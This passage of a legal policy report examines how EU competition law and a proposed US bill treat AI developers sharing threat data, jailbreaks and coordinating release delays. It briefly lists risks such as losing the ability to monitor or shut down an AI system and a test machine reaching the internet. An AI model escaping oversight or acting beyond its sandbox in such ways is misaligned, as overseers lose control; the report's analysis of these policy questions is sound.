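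The two sides are therefore partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Schnabel and Crane's best evidence concerns sharing information about distillation, while the Chamber asked its panel about coordinated releases. Careful design and some guidance should be enough for sharing threat data, but not for a joint slowdown.

### The exemption EU law already contains

Article 101(3) is a general exemption that any company can rely on without applying for it. Its four conditions matter only if an exchange restricts competition, and then the members have to prove that they meet all four.

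#### Efficiency gains

The European Commission lists several benefits of information exchange that can count as efficiency gains. In one example, online marketplaces share data about sellers of counterfeit goods, which helps each marketplace identify fakes and protect its customers from buying them. AI developers that share data about malware groups could claim a very similar gain.

Based on this and the Commission's example about social media platforms, developers can argue that sharing an attacker's details does not restrict competition and, if an authority disagrees, that the benefits justify it. Both arguments are weaker for distillation, because a company accused of it may well sell a rival model, whereas a seller of fake handbags doesn't usually run a rival marketplace.

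Members also need evidence of the gain, such as records of how many warnings led another developer to block an attacker or fix a fault.

#### Indispensability

The companies must prove that they chose the least restrictive means of achieving the gain. For example, the European Commission says that companies generally do not need each other's individual figures for benchmarking, because an industry ranking would be enough.

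Individual network addresses should pass this test, but the names of the developers that reported them probably would not. Firm A's trial results for Model 5 would probably fail too, because sending rivals the ten tasks would protect nearly as well.

The safeguards reduce the chance that an exchange restricts competition at all. Under the indispensability condition, they also help to prove that any remaining restriction was necessary. A group that could have used a trustee but swapped raw reports by email because it was quicker would find this very hard to prove.

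#### Benefit to consumers

The gains that reach consumers must outweigh the harm to competition. The European Commission considers this more likely when the participants have little market power, so an exchange among the largest AI developers is less likely to meet this condition.

A further difficulty is that many of those who benefit are not the developers' customers. When Firm B blocks a criminal group, the main beneficiary may be a hospital that has never bought an AI model. Under the Commission's approach to sustainability agreements, benefits to wider society count only if the consumers in the market substantially overlap with those who benefit, or form part of that group. Many businesses that buy AI services are also targets for hackers, so developers have a good argument that the two groups overlap. Figures showing how many of the protected organisations were customers would strengthen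 it.

#### Competition not eliminated

The exchange must not allow its members to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Developers that share only attack data still compete on price, capability, release dates and how well their safeguards work. The bigger danger is that the exchange shuts out smaller developers, so its admission rules would be important evidence.

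A well-run exchange of indicators and jailbreaks could probably meet all four conditions of Article 101(3). That makes the case for a special exemption weaker in Europe than in the United States, because the article explicitly allows companies to justify a restriction of competition by its benefits. But companies may not learn for years whether an authority or court agrees.

### How to get an answer in advance

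#### Self-assessment

The European Commission provides a flowchart for companies to assess their own information exchanges. They first ask whether they compete with each other and why they want to exchange the information. Next they consider whether the information is commercially sensitive and, if so, whether they can make it less sensitive or control who uses it. They then check whether the exchange could foreclose competitors, what benefits it has, and whether it would meet the conditions of Article 101(3).

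According to the flowchart, an exchange that is unlikely to influence competitors' strategy today may do so later. An AI exchange should therefore repeat its assessment at least once a year, and whenever it adds a field to its reporting form. A "model affected" field, for instance, might be harmless while every member has many products on sale, but could reveal a great deal once a member enters a model that is still in testing.

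#### Informal guidance letters

Companies can also ask the Commission for a guidance letter. A 2004 notice first set out the procedure, but its conditions were so strict that companies hardly ever used it, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). The Commission issued none until 2020, when it approved two forms of cooperation in health care during the Covid-19 pandemic, as A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law* explains. In October 2022, the Commission relaxed the conditions in a new notice.

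A request for informal guidance must raise a "novel or unresolved" question and include the applicants' own preliminary assessment. If the Commission agrees to answer, its letter summarises the facts and gives its main legal reasoning. Cuatrecasas' *New commission notice on informal guidance concerning articles 101 and 102 TFEU* warns that although applicants may withdraw a request, the Commission keeps the information and may use it to open a case. AI developers that already exchange messages should have a lawyer review those messages before applying.

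The European Commission issued the first two letters under the new notice on 9 July 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025). One went to APM Terminals, a port operator that wanted to buy electric equipment jointly with other operators and agree on technical specifications. Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications* reports that the operators had to cap the demand they pooled and exchange only the sensitive information that was strictly necessary. The letter applies for five years and only within the European Economic Area.

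APM Terminals applied in December 2024 and waited about seven months. That is too long for a warning about a live attack but acceptable for settling the rules of a permanent exchange.

The other letter concerned carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. As Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory* explains, Germany's competition authority approved the plan for Germany in June 2024, and the Commission then accepted it under strict conditions. AI developers could also start with a national authority, although its approval would not settle whether their exchange is lawful in other countries.

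The Commission does not appear to have issued a letter about AI safety. It would probably welcome a request, because according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment*, it has long been frustrated that companies so rarely ask. The Frontier Model Forum or a future trustee could usefully put these questions to it:

- Can the leading developers share individual attack indicators through a trustee, despite the Guidelines' advice to aggregate the contents of a data pool?
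- Can a developer send rivals a test for a dangerous ability, without its own results, if they may guess why it sent the test?
- Can the exchange give jailbreaks only to members that pass a security test?

The companies would have to describe a real plan, because the Commission does not answer purely hypothetical questions. Its letter would not bind the courts, but a favourable one would give cautious lawyers much better support than their own opinion.

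#### A decision under Article 10

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 offers more certainty. It allows the Commission to decide, where the EU's public interest requires it, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). National courts and authorities may not contradict such a decision. But the Commission acts on its own initiative, so companies have no right to a decision, and the Commission has apparently never made one.

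In 2025, the Commission consulted on revising Regulation 1/2003. A revised regulation could let companies apply for an Article 10 decision on security cooperation of public importance, but AI developers should plan around the existing rules. A guidance letter is a more realistic option than an Article 10 decision.

### What the American bill would do

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate bill is S. 5105. The U.S. House version, H.R. 9914, also has sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk from AI:

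- theft, distillation, development or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity they control, in a way that significantly threatens American national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant effect on security or public health;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down an AI system;
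- AI that improves itself and so creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Under the bill, companies could exchange information and help each other deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. In both cases, they would have to act only to deal with the risks, and would have to meet further conditions.

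| Condition | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Exclusive purpose | No more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose |
| Internal controls | A company that receives information must use it for security and take reasonable steps to limit other uses |
| Burden of proof | A company that claims the exemption must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose |
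| Advance notice | Before a joint delay or limit, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict |
| Injunctions | The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct if the companies cannot prove their defence, or if it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall |

The exemption would fit some of the reports that cause the most trouble under Article 101. If Firm A told rivals that Model 5 could write working attack code, it could plausibly claim to be warning them about an offensive cyber weapon. It might not be able to use the exemption for a minor near miss, such as a test machine that reached the internet but did nothing there, though such a report seldom needs one.

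The bill has made little visible progress. The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists no action since. The bill's sponsors also tried to attach the idea to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

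### Whether the bill would shelter collusion

Schnabel and Crane think the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division who is now at the think tank American Compass, takes a similar view. In a release from Sen. Jim Banks' office, Slater accepts that information sharing between rivals can create competition risks but considers the exemption well crafted to minimise them.

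This argument is fairly convincing for information sharing. The bill does not protect price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. But the 2015 Act also excludes customer lists and information about future competitive planning, and the new bill does not. The omission may be deliberate, because a warning about an unreleased model can easily reveal a company's plans. Firm A might therefore be able to defend sharing Model 5's April release date, if a court accepted that it did so only for security.

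The protection for joint delays is much riskier. The bill's ban on price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to delays and limits. Three developers might therefore claim that an agreement not to supply a Chinese company was a "limit" on the use of AI that reduced distillation. The express ban on boycotts would not stop them, though they would still need to prove that the agreement's only purpose was security.

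The sponsors' summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only before a joint delay or limit. The bill sets no waiting period, requires no approval, and puts no maximum length on a delay. It also exempts the notice from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a better model was late.

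The sponsors broadened the protection for delays before they introduced the bill. Their earlier draft, in the Congressional Record of 13 July 2026, protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay. The bill introduced ten days later protected companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements". If Congress wants to encourage threat sharing without these risks, it could pass the information-sharing part alone, or at least set an end date for every delay and require each notice to be published afterwards.

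The bill might also fail to reassure a lawyer who refuses to approve a phone call under today's law. A company would have to prove its defence in court, possibly after years of litigation, and nobody yet knows what counts as an "insubstantial" commercial purpose. The exemption would most help companies that already have the records and controls a careful design requires.

### Why the bill would not protect anyone under EU law

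The bill uses the 2015 Act's definition of "antitrust laws", which covers American federal law and some state law but not Article 101. Congress could not suspend Article 101 anyway.

Companies also could not argue that American law had forced them to cooperate, because the bill only permits cooperation. If two developers delayed releasing a model in Europe under an agreement that was exempt in the United States, the European Commission could still investigate them.

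The written notice might even make the Commission's work easier. The bill restricts what the US government may do with the notice, but the Commission could still ask the companies for their own copies. A document describing an agreement to limit a product's release would be awkward evidence for the companies, because the EU treaty prohibits agreements to limit technical development.

An exchange whose members sell in both the EU and the United States should therefore design its rules for Article 101 and treat any American exemption as extra protection. Otherwise, a report that its lawyers had cleared under American law could infringe Article 101, for example because it included the planned release date of a member's next model.

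The EU could create its own exemption for a category of agreements, known as a block exemption, as it has done before for information sharing. Until March 2017, a regulation exempted insurers that jointly compiled statistics on past claims, provided that, among other conditions, they hid individual insurers' identities and made the results available to other insurers on fair terms. The Commission let the regulation expire because it considered general guidance sufficient, and insurers now have to assess such cooperation themselves. Before giving AI developers a block exemption, the Commission would probably want good evidence that Article 101 was preventing useful warnings. Developers could start gathering that evidence by asking for a guidance letter.
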